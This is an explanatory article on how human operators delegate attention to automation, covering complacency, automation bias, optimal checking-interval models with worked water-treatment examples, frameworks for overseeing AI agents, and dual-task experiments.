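# Delegating attention to automation: freed capacity and the risk of over-reliance

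## What it means to delegate attention to automation

Delegating attention to automation means leaving a task to a machine and moving some or all of one's attention away from it. People who run automated systems in chemical plants, cockpits and control rooms often do this when the machine handles a task well. It frees them for other work, but it also means that nobody may be watching when the machine fails. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, have written about the habit for more than forty years.

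An operator on the night shift at a water treatment works might have three tasks. An automatic controller handles one by reading a sensor in the outgoing water and adjusting a pump to keep the chlorine at its target level. The operator does the other two, balancing two reservoirs with a set of valves and answering radio calls from repair crews. These two are the *concurrent tasks*. While the controller runs, the operator can watch the chlorine display or spend that time on the reservoirs and the crews. The time and attention that the controller releases are *freed capacity*, whether or not the operator uses them well.

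In a hypothetical case, a proper look at the display takes 20 seconds. Looking every five minutes takes four minutes an hour, while looking every half hour takes 40 seconds, which frees three minutes and 20 seconds an hour for other work. But with half-hourly looks, a fault that begins at a random moment goes unseen for 15 minutes on average, instead of two and a half. Whether looking less often is worthwhile depends on how often the controller fails, how much harm 15 minutes of wrong dosing does, and how much the reservoirs and crews benefit from the extra minutes.

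### Handing over a task and ceasing to check it

"Leave it to the controller" can refer to two different decisions. One is to have the controller adjust the pump instead of the operator. The other is for the operator to stop checking whether the adjustments are right. Switching on the controller settles only the first. Once it has taken over the dosing completely, the controller does the same work whether the operator reads the display every five minutes or only once, at the start of the shift.

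People understandably confuse controlling a process with monitoring it, because manual work combines the two. Someone who adjusts a pump by hand has to read the chlorine level to do it. Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they look at as part of their control task, but may be poor at noticing changes in the others. With automation, looking becomes a separate task that takes its own effort, and the work no longer requires anyone to do it.

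*Monitoring*, which means checking the automation's behaviour or the raw information behind it, also varies in depth. A glance at the display confirms that the sensor reading is on target. A hand test of a water sample would also expose a fouled sensor, which the display cannot. An operator who relies on an alarm hands over the monitoring along with the task. Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm system stops working.

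Handing over a task does not entail ceasing to check it, but much of the gain from handing it over comes from checking less than manual control would require. An operator who recalculated every dose by hand would have no more time than before the works installed the controller, and possibly less.

### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave an early statement of the problem, which is that the people who used to run a process have to monitor it once it is automated. Her paper dealt mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. It begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer automates whatever he can work out how to automate and leaves the operator with the rest, which Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". These typically include checking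 that the automation runs correctly and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it does not.

Automation makes it harder for an operator to take over. Manual skill fades without practice, so a formerly expert operator who has spent a long time monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner and set it oscillating. When the operator has to take over, something is usually already wrong. The operator also needs time to learn the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act quickly after an alarm doesn't have that time.

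She was more critical of monitoring. Citing earlier work on vigilance, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She added that operators will not monitor automation effectively after it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that operators cannot check in real time that the computer follows its rules, because it was installed to do the job better than they can, faster and on more variables at once. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was too poor for the task, it is unclear on what basis they could do even that.

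Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the dosing pump at the water works slowly clogs. The controller drives the pump harder, and the chlorine reading stays on target until the pump can go no faster. Checking the reading every five minutes would reveal nothing until then. Bainbridge concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously", and that the automation should monitor its own variables for unusual movements. She also proposed that operators take manual control for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was not possible. She thought the most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, might need the most spending on operator training. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

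Her argument suggests that an operator may stop checking without ever weighing the trade-offs and deciding to stop. The operator means to look every five minutes, sees nothing wrong for three months, and gradually stops looking. However, her half-hour limit concerns unbroken watching of a nearly static display. It applies less to someone who looks up from the reservoir valves every few minutes, which is the more common situation when people delegate attention to do other work.

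### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Most later writers take their vocabulary from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, which distinguished the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation.

*Use* is the voluntary switching on or off of automation by its operators.

*Misuse* here means over-reliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. It does not imply malice. An operator who misuses the chlorine controller relies on it more than its performance warrants, quite possibly while working hard on another task.

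*Disuse* is the neglect or under-use of automation. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) cited paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless management was present. Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and traced many of them to designers ignoring how rare the dangerous condition is. If chlorine drops dangerously low in one hour out of 1,000, an alarm that catches every drop but also sounds in 1% of the other hours will give about ten false warnings for each true one, and operators will soon learn to ignore it.

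*Abuse* occurs when designers or managers automate functions without properly considering the effects on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the machinery. Abuse can promote misuse and disuse. If the water company cuts the night shift from two people to one because the dosing "runs itself", the remaining operator may stop checking it because the staffing plan leaves too little time.

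*A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army Research Laboratory report (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), uses a rational decision maker as the standard for how much to rely on automation. Such a person relies on an aid whenever doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. Relying on the aid when ignoring it would give a better result is misuse, and ignoring it when relying on it would give a better result is disuse. The automation's *reliability*, the share of cases it handles correctly, therefore has to be compared with how well the person would do alone. If all errors are equally serious, an operator who is right 90% of the time should rely on a controller that is right 95% of the time, but an operator who is right 99% of the time should not. Even the better operator may be right to leave the dosing to the controller, though, if the reservoirs would otherwise overflow.

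### Complacency, automation bias and trust

In everyday use, *complacency* suggests smugness or wilful neglect. An older technical definition, which Dzindolet and colleagues quote from the aviation researcher Earl Wiener, also describes a state of mind, one with "a low index of suspicion". Researchers have since moved towards defining complacency by behaviour. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) write in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that definitions vary but mostly share three elements: a human monitors an automated system, does so at less than an optimal or normative rate, and performs worse as a result. In the water works, that would mean an operator who checks the dosing less often than some stated standard requires and so misses a failure or catches it late. Applying this definition requires a source for the standard, such as a model that weighs the time and effort of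 a check against the harm from an undetected fault.

*Automation bias* concerns advice and alerts. Dzindolet and colleagues take the term from the psychologists Mosier and Skitka, who used it for the tendency to let an automated cue stand in for one's own search for information. The shortcut saves effort and is often appropriate. Where it goes wrong, it produces two sorts of mistake. Suppose a fouled sensor gives a false low reading, the software recommends more chlorine, and the operator raises the dose without testing a sample. Acting on wrong advice in this way is a *commission error*. If the chlorine really is falling, the alarm stays silent and the operator does nothing because no alarm has sounded, that is an *omission error*. (Merritt and colleagues define omission differently, as a failure to act on an accurate signal.)

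Mosier and Skitka offered three explanations for this kind of over-reliance. People may be saving mental effort, they may defer to the computer as an expert, or they may feel less responsible because they share the job with it, as people sometimes do when they work in a group.

Writers disagree on where complacency stops and automation bias starts. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, tie automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) attributes both omission and commission errors to automation bias, and treats the two as overlapping, with attention central to each. The broader usage fits the water works better, because an operator who ignores the dosing when no alarm has sounded is both monitoring too little and relying on the alarm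 instead of looking for problems.

*Trust* is a belief about the machine, and reliance is what a person does with it. Dzindolet and colleagues describe two accounts of trust. Muir modelled it on trust between people, so a machine seems trustworthy if it is predictable and dependable and inspires faith that it will behave as expected in unfamiliar situations. Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman equated trust with the perceived probability that the system will perform correctly in a given situation. On either account, an operator's neglect of a display is weak evidence of trust. Merritt and colleagues point out that *workload*, the demand of a person's tasks at a given time, may pull attention away from monitoring even when trust is low. For example, an operator who distrusts the controller may still neglect its display while responding to a radio call about a burst main.

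### What a missed failure proves

Shifting attention away from reliable automation may be rational and still make its failures harder to catch. Merritt and colleagues make both points, drawing on the 2010 review, which found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Unless people monitor the automation continuously, a failure between checks goes unseen for a while, even if they follow the best available schedule.

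For this reason, a missed failure does not by itself show bad judgement. Suppose two operators have each checked a controller every half hour for years. If one controller fails a minute before a scheduled check, its operator catches the failure quickly. If the other fails a minute after a check, the failure can go unnoticed for almost half an hour, and investigators may blame complacency for the resulting accident. Merritt and colleagues call it somewhat circular to infer complacency only from an error, since the assumed outcome then becomes part of the definition. Some researchers would rather compare the person's actual checking rate with an optimal one. The usual three-part definition allows for this if investigators establish the low monitoring separately instead of deducing it from the damage. A clean record does not by itself show good judgement either, since an operator who never checks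 may keep one until the controller fails.

Measures of misuse can have a similar flaw. Dzindolet and colleagues measured misuse as the probability that a person errs when the aid errs, and disuse as the probability that the person errs when the aid is correct. If an aid is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a person alone would be right in 70, someone who always follows the aid makes 10 errors instead of 30, yet scores the maximum on misuse and zero on disuse. The misuse score does reflect a real shortfall, since a person who caught a few of the aid's errors would do better still, but it doesn't measure whether catching them would have been worth the effort.

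Sometimes the problem is the design of the job. If Bainbridge is right that people cannot watch for rare abnormalities for long, or check a fast computer in real time, then some operators miss failures that nobody in their position would have caught. *Complacency*, an article from the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes the researchers Moray and Inagaki, who similarly argue that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator when poor system design may be responsible. The article also reports a proposal by the safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones to drop the label and ask about risk instead. A person may have failed to perceive a risk, or may have perceived it and judged it small enough to accept. An operator who did not know that sensors foul needs better information. An operator who knew, but still looked only every half hour because the reservoirs needed attention, chose between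 competing tasks. Judging that choice requires knowing the controller's record up to that night and what else the shift demanded.

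## Models of how often an operator should check

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000, and Moray again in 2003, that researchers can infer complacency only by showing that an operator checked the automation less often than an optimal observer would have. The optimal observer is a hypothetical person who knows how often the automation fails, how serious a failure would be and how important the other tasks are, and who divides attention accordingly.

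### The optimal observer

If automation rarely fails and other work is pressing, the optimal observer ignores it most of the time. An operator who does the same may therefore be right, since watching more closely may waste attention.

Even an optimal observer will miss failures that begin and end between looks, so a low detection rate in a laboratory doesn't establish complacency. To establish it, an investigator needs a record of where the operator looked, for instance from an eye tracker, and a calculation of where the operator should have looked.

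Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, cite a survey in which more than half of a group of leading airline captains named complacency as the main cause of aviation accidents. They also describe a dispute over whether complacency, workload, trust and situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you) are "folk" models with little science behind them. The reply they cite uses experimental evidence and computational models to defend the last three, but not complacency.

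One problem with the optimal-observer standard is that operators have to act on their beliefs. Aerossurance quotes Innes-Jones's description of an operator who weighs the perceived benefit of monitoring less, a lower workload, against the perceived risk that the automation will fail. An operator who underestimates the risk can weigh the two correctly and still check far too seldom.

### A simple checking model

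The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. It measures every loss in one unit, the value of a second of the operator's attention.

Suppose the operator at the water works checks the chlorine display every *T* seconds. Each check costs *c*. The controller fails at random, at an average rate of λ per second, and each second of undetected failure costs *L*. A check always reveals a failure, and the operator fixes it at once.

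Checking then costs *c*/*T* per second. A failure that begins at a random moment between two checks lasts *T*/2 seconds on average before the operator finds it, and so does *LT*/2 of harm. Since failures arrive at rate λ, the harm averages λ*LT*/2 per second. Adding the two gives

cost per second = *c*/*T* + λ*LT*/2.

A longer interval lowers the cost of checking and raises the cost of failures. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to *T*, which is −*c*/*T*² + λ*L*/2, equals zero. That gives the best interval, *T\**, and the least cost:

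*T\** = √(2*c*/(λ*L*))

least cost per second = √(2*c*λ*L*)

The optimal checking rate is 1/*T\**, where the operator loses as much to checking as to undetected failures. Warehouse managers use a formula of the same form to decide how often to reorder stock.

Suppose a check takes five seconds (*c* = 5) and each second of undetected failure is as bad as losing two seconds of the operator's time (*L* = 2). With one failure an hour, λ is 1/3,600 and the best interval is √18,000, or about 134 seconds, so the operator spends under 4% of the shift looking at the display. If the controller fails once in ten hours, the best interval is about 424 seconds and the share falls to just over 1%. The best interval grows with the square root of the average time between failures, so making failures ten times rarer lengthens it only about 3.2 times.

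An operator who checks at these intervals can miss many failures. If each failure shows on the display for only 60 seconds, as it might in a laboratory task, an operator who still checks every 134 seconds would catch 60/134 of them, or about 45%. The table also includes an even more reliable controller.

| Failures | Best interval | Least cost per hour | Share caught within 60 seconds | Misses per hour |
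|---|---|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 134 s | 268 units | 45% | 0.55 |
| One in 10 hours | 424 s | 85 units | 14% | 0.09 |
| One in 100 hours | 1,342 s | 27 units | 4.5% | 0.01 |

As the controller improves, the operator's detection rate falls sharply, but the number of missed failures also falls because fewer failures occur. A researcher who reports only the detection rate would conclude that reliable automation had made the operator worse, even though a plant manager who counts missed failures would see an improvement.

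The schedule in the table assumes that the harm continues until the operator finds the failure. If the harm stopped by itself after 60 seconds, the operator at the one-an-hour controller would do best never to look. A glance at a random moment would have a 1 in 60 chance of finding a failure in progress, and finding one would prevent 30 seconds of harm on average, or 60 units. The expected benefit of a glance is therefore one unit, which is less than the five units lost by looking. Participants in an experiment may care about detecting failures because the experimenter asked them to, which amounts to a much higher *L*. But unless the experimenter tells them how much a miss matters relative to the other tasks, there is no single optimum to compare them with.

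Irregular checks also delay detection. An operator who checks at random moments, every *T* seconds on average, leaves a failure undetected for an average of *T* seconds, rather than the *T*/2 of regular checks, because failures tend to fall in the long gaps. Even at the best average gap, the combined loss from checking and late detection is about 41% higher with random checks than with regular ones.

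### When handing over the task pays

Delegation pays if the attention it frees is worth more than the checking and the harm together. Suppose that the controller frees 0.3 units a second, or 30% of the operator's attention, and that the operator would have made no errors by hand. The gain per second is 0.3 − √(2*c*λ*L*). With *c* = 5 and *L* = 2, this stays positive until λ reaches 0.0045 a second, or about 16 failures an hour. At that point the operator is checking every 33 seconds and gains nothing from the automation. (This break-even point is a number of failures per hour, so it does not translate directly into a share of cases handled correctly, such as the figure of about 70% that experimenters have proposed for diagnostic aids.)

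The seemingly high tolerance of sixteen failures an hour depends on generous assumptions, above all that the operator knows the failure rate and keeps to the schedule.

Waiting *k* times the best interval between checks divides the burden of checking by *k* and multiplies the harm by *k*. The two are equal at the best interval, so their total rises by a factor of (*k* + 1/*k*)/2. Small errors hardly matter, and checking either half or twice as often as one should adds 25% to the total. The optimal-observer standard is therefore less strict than it first appears, because such a small difference is not a sensible reason to call an operator complacent.

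If the operator believes that failures are 100 times rarer than they are, however, the interval between checks will be ten times too long and the loss about five times the minimum. For the controller that fails once an hour, that means looking every 22 minutes and losing about 0.38 units a second. This is more than the 0.3 that delegation frees, so the operator would have done better to dose the water by hand. Delegation to this controller stops being worthwhile once the operator underestimates its failure rate by a factor of about 63.

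An error of that size is plausible, because a period without failures is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A controller that fails once in 100 hours on average has about a one in five chance of running for 160 hours, roughly a month of one person's shifts, without failing. After such a month, the operator can rule out only failure rates worse than about one in 53 hours at the 95% confidence level, and so cannot tell at that level whether the controller fails every 100 hours or every 10,000.

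The operator's record of failures also depends on how often they check. If failures show for only 60 seconds, an operator who looks every 134 seconds sees fewer than half of them. If the operator assumes these are all the failures and puts that lower rate into the formula, it gives a longer interval, which reveals even fewer failures. Each recalculation seems reasonable to the operator, but the interval grows until it settles at 300 seconds. The operator then sees only one failure in five and believes the controller fails a fifth as often as it does.

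### Relaxing the assumptions

Real checks can miss failures. If each check has an independent probability *p* of revealing a failure, the average time to detection rises from *T*/2 to *T*(1/*p* − 1/2). When *p* is one half, the best interval for the one-an-hour controller falls from 134 to about 77 seconds, and the minimum cost rises by 73%. If *p* is below about 12%, the operator should take the task back. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because looking at the display again won't reveal a fouled sensor.

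Failures also tend to cluster, for instance after maintenance or during a storm. A controller might still average one failure an hour, but fail at a rate of 8.2 an hour during one hour in ten and 0.2 an hour the rest of the time. An operator who can tell the bad hours from the good ones should look every 47 seconds in the bad ones and every five minutes otherwise, which reduces the expected loss by about 31% compared with looking every 134 seconds throughout. The best policy is then to look rarely while there is reason to think conditions are normal, and to start looking more often soon after any sign of trouble, including a single failure. The danger is the first failure of a bad spell, because it comes when the operator has good reason to be looking elsewhere.

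In many jobs, someone other than the operator bears the harm. An operator who counts only a quarter of it will choose a checking interval twice as long as the one that is best for everybody overall. The total cost rises by only 25%, but the operator spends half as much on checking while the people drinking the water suffer twice the harm. Better information about the failure rate would not help, because the operator has not misjudged anything.

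An operator who finds a failure usually still has to fix it. Suppose it takes another minute to work out what the plant is doing, and the harm continues during that time. That minute doesn't change the best interval between checks, because it follows every failure however soon the operator finds it, but it lowers the break-even point from about 16 failures an hour to about four. The best interval does change if the operator's understanding also fades between checks. If every second since the last check adds half a second of catching up, the operator should check every 95 seconds instead of every 134. Bainbridge's example of operators who came in early suggests that for a large plant the catching up may outweigh everything else in the formula.

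The term *c* represents what the operator could have achieved on other work during the five seconds a check takes. If the reservoirs become four times as urgent, *c* quadruples and the best interval between checks doubles. A drop in monitoring under heavy load is therefore weak evidence of complacency.

### Bagheri and Jamieson's sampling model

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) built an optimal-observer model for an actual experimental task and applied it to results that other researchers had read as complacency. Participants in the task, a flight simulation, handled several jobs at once, one of them automated. "Sampling" here means looking at a source of information from time to time. The model assigns a penalty to the way a participant divides attention among the jobs, which can then be compared with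 the lowest achievable penalty.

They found that the best sampling strategy should be the same whatever the reliability of the automation. This contradicts the square-root formula, in which rarer failures justify fewer looks, probably because the two use different cost functions. Under the formula, the operator can trade missed failures against other work. But if the operator has to catch every failure, and each one stays visible for 60 seconds, the schedule with the fewest looks is one every 60 seconds, whether the automation fails ten times an hour or once. Reliability then affects how often a look finds a failure, but not when the operator should look. The same is true of any cost function that sets the schedule by how quickly the operator must notice a failure, regardless of how common failures are.

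The right standard depends on the job. A fixed deadline makes sense for a failure that could destroy an aircraft, at least until such failures become so rare that even that outcome does not justify the checking. The trade-off makes more sense for a failure that is only a nuisance. A participant who looks less often because the automation has proved reliable is behaving well by the square-root formula, but would count as complacent under a standard that ignores reliability.

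Bagheri and Jamieson then applied their model to the earlier data. Participants whose automation stayed highly reliable throughout showed more "expensive" monitoring than the others, meaning that they divided their attention less efficiently than they could have. This agrees with the usual account of complacency. But these participants' monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with the conclusion that complacency had caused the poor performance overall.

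This argument is strongest against the idea that people start out attentive and relax as they come to trust the automation. If that were the cause, their monitoring should have worsened as the automation kept working. An improvement looks more like people learning to share their attention in an unfamiliar task. The argument is weaker against defining complacency by behaviour, since a participant can improve steadily and still remain below the standard.

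### Models of what operators actually do

An optimal-observer model gives a checking schedule but doesn't explain how a person would arrive at it or fail to do so. Psychologists have built other models to reproduce how people actually check.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation of a person working with automation. A connectionist model is a network of simple linked units whose links change strength with experience. Such a network can form habits without explicitly weighing costs. The paper starts from the premise that researchers knew a good deal about when complacency occurs and how to prevent it, but had little psychological theory to explain either.

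The simulation reproduced the established decline in monitoring under automation, along with the known effects of task complexity and of constant versus variable automation reliability. It also reproduced the effect of handing control back to the operator at intervals, which is the "adaptive recovery" in the paper's title.

That last result distinguishes a learning model from the checking formula. In the formula, a spell of manual control changes the best checking interval only if the operator learns something from it about the failure rate or the costs. In a learning model, it can restore a weakened habit of checking even if the operator's estimate of the risk stays the same. This fits the worry that operators gradually stop checking without deciding to. The evidence is indirect, however, because the model reproduces findings that researchers already knew. This shows that such learning could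 be the cause, but other mechanisms might reproduce the findings too.

SEEV is a simpler, descriptive model. Wang and Pinto explain that researchers developed it for aviation to calculate how people spread their visual attention over the areas of a display, and later extended it to drivers. Its four components are salience (how much an area stands out), the effort of looking there, the expectancy of finding something, and the value of what one might find. Effort, expectancy and value correspond to *c*, λ and *L* in the checking formula, but salience has no counterpart. An operator who knows the risks precisely may still check the wrong thing, because a flashing but trivial indicator can draw looks that the optimal observer would have given to a less noticeable display with more at stake.

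### A framework for delegating to AI agents

The older models assume a gauge that an operator can read in seconds. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a person, produce code, reports and transactions that can take much longer to check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, sets out a framework for such cases. It covers delegation by people to agents and by agents to one another or to people. The framework is a set of design proposals, with no experiment and no formula for how often to check, but much of it can be described in the terms of the checking model.

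They distinguish continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring, and want the parties to agree on the timing of progress reports before the work starts. Event-triggered monitoring, which resembles an alarm, reduces the need for periodic checks, but somebody still has to look for the failures that don't trigger it. If an alarm caught 99% of failures in the earlier example, leaving one silent failure in 100 hours, the operator should still look every 22 minutes.

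How closely to monitor depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues list verifiability and reversibility among the characteristics that matter. Verifiability is how easily a result can be confirmed, and at what expense. Formal proofs and code with automated tests are easy and inexpensive to confirm, while open-ended research calls for expensive human oversight or a highly trusted agent. Actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a database or sending an email to an outsider, need stricter control than drafting the email. The checking model needs amending for irreversible acts, because it assumes that harm builds up second by second until someone stops it. An irreversible act does all its harm at once, so the operator has to check beforehand because later checks can't reduce the harm.

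One of their proposals, "contract-first decomposition", directly addresses the effort of checking. A person or agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective or complex to verify, or verifying it would take too many resources, the delegator divides the task further until each piece suits an available method, such as an automated test. The proposal suits tasks that divide cleanly, but it helps less when quality depends on how the pieces fit together, because every piece may pass its test while the whole is wrong.

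Delegation also has a fixed overhead, in which Tomašev and colleagues include negotiation, drawing up the contract and verification. They conclude that there is a "complexity floor" below which short, predictable tasks of little consequence may not be worth putting through the procedure. In the checking example, delegating to the controller that fails once an hour yields a net gain of about 0.23 units a second. If setting up the handover took a minute of the operator's time, any task shorter than about four and a half minutes would be quicker to do by hand.

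Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of span of control, the number of workers one manager can effectively manage, to ask how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. The checking model gives a rough ceiling of 26 agents, since one person making five-second checks every 134 seconds could in principle cover that many while doing nothing else. But Tomašev and colleagues note that verifying long chains of reasoning and switching between contexts impede reliable error detection. If each switch adds 20 seconds, a check takes 25 seconds, the best interval rises to 300 seconds, and the ceiling falls to 12 agents. This lower ceiling still assumes that agents fail independently. Tomašev and colleagues warn that too little diversity among the agents makes failures more correlated, so several could go wrong while the overseer is busy with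 one of them.

### When the worker chooses and the institution pays

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML) models a case where the person who decides how much to check does not bear the full consequences of errors. The model covers single tasks, such as a diagnosis, rather than a continuous process. A worker chooses how likely they are to hand the task to an AI system and how much effort to put into verifying the output. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task by hand.

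Let *p*<sub>w</sub> be the chance that the worker succeeds alone, *p*<sub>a</sub> the chance that the AI does, and φ the chance that the worker's checking exposes an AI error. A delegated task then succeeds with probability

*p*<sub>a</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>a</sub>) × φ × *p*<sub>w</sub>.

The second term covers cases where the AI fails, the worker notices, and the worker's own attempt succeeds. More effort raises φ, with diminishing returns, and each added unit of effort is at least as burdensome as the last. In the paper's main example, *p*<sub>w</sub> is 0.75 and *p*<sub>a</sub> is 0.65, so delegating without checking lowers the success rate by ten percentage points. A worker who catches about 38% of the AI's errors makes up the difference.

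The worker and the institution both weigh success against effort, but with different stakes. In the example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which counts only 30% of the worker's effort. A worker who delegates without checking loses 1.4 units in lower success but saves the whole effort of doing the task. If that effort is worth 2 units, the worker gains 0.6. The institution loses 2.6 units in success and recovers 0.6 in effort, so it ends up 2 units worse off. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation, because the worker has not misjudged the AI and is not biased.

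Such a worker relies on the automation too much, and so misuses it, when judged by the institution's stakes, but relies on it about the right amount when judged by the worker's own. Training the worker to distrust the AI would be an odd response, since the worker already knows exactly how good it is.

The model also predicts that a slight change in a worker's skill or in the AI can abruptly change how the worker delegates. For a given level of checking, the worker's payoff is linear in the probability of delegating, so the best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing. Workers do the task manually, delegate and check, or delegate without checking. In the checking model, by contrast, the best interval between checks lengthens gradually as the automation improves. The abruptness depends partly on the linear payoff. When Huang and colleagues added a penalty that rises ever more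 steeply with the amount delegated, some workers delegated only part of the time and the transition became smoother.

A better AI can leave the institution worse off. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 0.65 to 0.70, and a worker who is poor at spotting errors takes 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand. With the weaker AI, this worker did the task by hand because delegating would have meant a loss of 1.4 units from lower success. With the better AI, that loss is only 0.7, so the worker delegates and gains 0.3, while the institution loses 1 unit compared with the manual work. Workers who are good at spotting errors, however, can delegate, catch enough of the failures and leave the institution better off.

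When Huang and colleagues let workers overestimate the AI, over-delegation increased and the institution lost out in more cases. When workers underestimated it, they did more work manually, and both gains and losses were smaller. Huang and colleagues also found that limited time can rule out manual work or thorough checking, which pushes workers towards delegating or checking less. Paying workers for verification that the institution can observe had the opposite effect, although how much it helped depended on the worker's ability. Such a reward would need to depend on whether workers find errors, not just on whether they keep a log.

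Huang and colleagues show how real data could be mapped to the model, using one clinician's results from a set of chest X-ray readings by 33 clinicians. This clinician matched the expert labels on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's output, while the AI alone did so in 14. The AI's help cut the time per case by about a third. Fitting the model to these figures implies that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors, even though checking took up most of the remaining time. However, the clinician's results with and without the AI differ by only two cases, and the calculation assumes that the clinician delegated the whole reading and then verified it. The clinician may instead have combined the AI's opinion with their own from the start. Huang and colleagues don't claim that the exercise validates the model's causal account. They also leave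 learning over time and the loss of skill to later work, so the model assumes that years of delegating don't change how well the clinician reads X-rays unaided.

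## Experiments on what the freed attention achieves

In the checking model, every second an operator does not spend on the chlorine display does some good at the reservoirs. Experimenters can test this assumption by giving people several tasks at once, automating one and measuring performance on the rest. If performance on the other tasks doesn't improve, the operator has taken on the risk of looking away from the automated one for no benefit.

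### Where the attention goes

In *When automation fails* (2025), Stasch and Mack at the Bundeswehr University Munich gave 48 people a simplified flight simulation with four tasks. The main task was to keep a drifting cursor centred with a joystick. The others were to watch lights and gauges for deviations, retune radios on request, and hold two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps. Each person did the tracking task in three conditions: by hand, with automation that never failed, and with automation that failed half the time. An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot.

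| Average result | Manual tracking | Automation fails half the time | Automation never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixations on the tracking task | 476 | 465 | 234 |
| Fixations on the other three tasks | 733 | 785 | 1,010 |
| Light and gauge deviations caught | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Radio calls handled correctly | 1.46 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Fuel-level error | 535 | 485 | 442 |

When faultless automation did the tracking, people looked at that task half as often, and they added slightly more looks at the other tasks than they had taken from tracking. Their performance on the other tasks improved less. They caught or handled about 10% more deviations and radio calls, and their fuel error fell by 17%. When the automation failed half the time, they watched the tracking cursor almost as often as when they steered it themselves, and none of the gains on the other tasks was statistically significant.

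This is fairly direct support for delegation, but the good automation was perfect, so nobody in that condition could lose anything by looking away.

Stasch and Mack also varied how people divided their attention. In some conditions, they described stormy weather, told participants to put tracking first, and gave higher scores for switching less between tasks. They meant this to produce a "stable" mode of cognitive control, in which a person holds on to one goal and ignores distractions. In other conditions, meant to produce a "flexible" mode, the weather was good, all tasks mattered equally, and frequent switching scored higher.

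When the unreliable automation handed back control, people in the stable mode tracked more accurately over the first two seconds than those in the flexible mode, by about 0.4 standard deviations. But they did worse on the other tasks. Averaged over all the automation conditions, their fuel error was 32% higher, and they caught 13% fewer deviations and handled 16% fewer radio calls. Even when the automation never failed, they looked at the cursor 281 times, compared with 188 in the flexible mode.

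The experiment doesn't show whether the better takeover is worth the extra fuel error, since that depends on how much each would matter in a real aircraft. Stasch and Mack also found no sign that the effect of either mode on performance depended on how reliable the automation was. Because the score rewarded switching itself, some participants may have moved their eyes just to raise their scores.

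### How reliable the automation must be

Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled earlier experiments to estimate how reliable diagnostic automation, meaning aids such as alarms that report the state of something, must be to help people. They put the break-even point at a reliability of about 70%, below which people tended to do worse with the aid than without it. The standard error was 14 percentage points, so even a range of one standard error either way runs from 56% to 84%. The estimate is therefore too imprecise to justify accepting an alarm that is 72% reliable and rejecting one that is 68% reliable.

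A poor aid can do harm because people may not ignore it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* reports that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability has dropped below about 75%, even if they would do better without it. High workload makes this worse. Someone with little else to do can check what the aid reports, which limits the damage from its errors, but a busy person can't and relies on the aid to protect the other tasks. Consistent with this, Wickens and Dixon found that reliability affected performance most under high workload, which is also when people most want help.

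There cannot be one break-even point for all jobs, because the benefit depends on how good the person is alone and whether they also look at the raw data. A calculation with invented accuracies shows why. Researchers measure how well a person or an aid distinguishes a fault from normal running by a quantity called sensitivity, written *d′*. For an unbiased judge who meets as many faults as non-faults, an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a *d′* of 1.35. If the person and the aid make independent errors, and the person weighs the two judgements ideally, their combined sensitivity is

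*d′*<sub>team</sub> = √(*d′*<sub>person</sub>² + *d′*<sub>aid</sub>²).

Suppose an operator is right 80% of the time alone (*d′* = 1.68) and an alarm is right 65% of the time (*d′* = 0.77). Together they reach a combined *d′* of 1.85, or about 82% accuracy, so the operator gains a little even though the alarm is less accurate than they are and below the 70% line. An operator who is too busy to read the gauges and just follows the alarm drops from 80% to 65%. The gain also vanishes if the errors aren't independent, for instance because the alarm and the operator both rely on the same fouled sensor.

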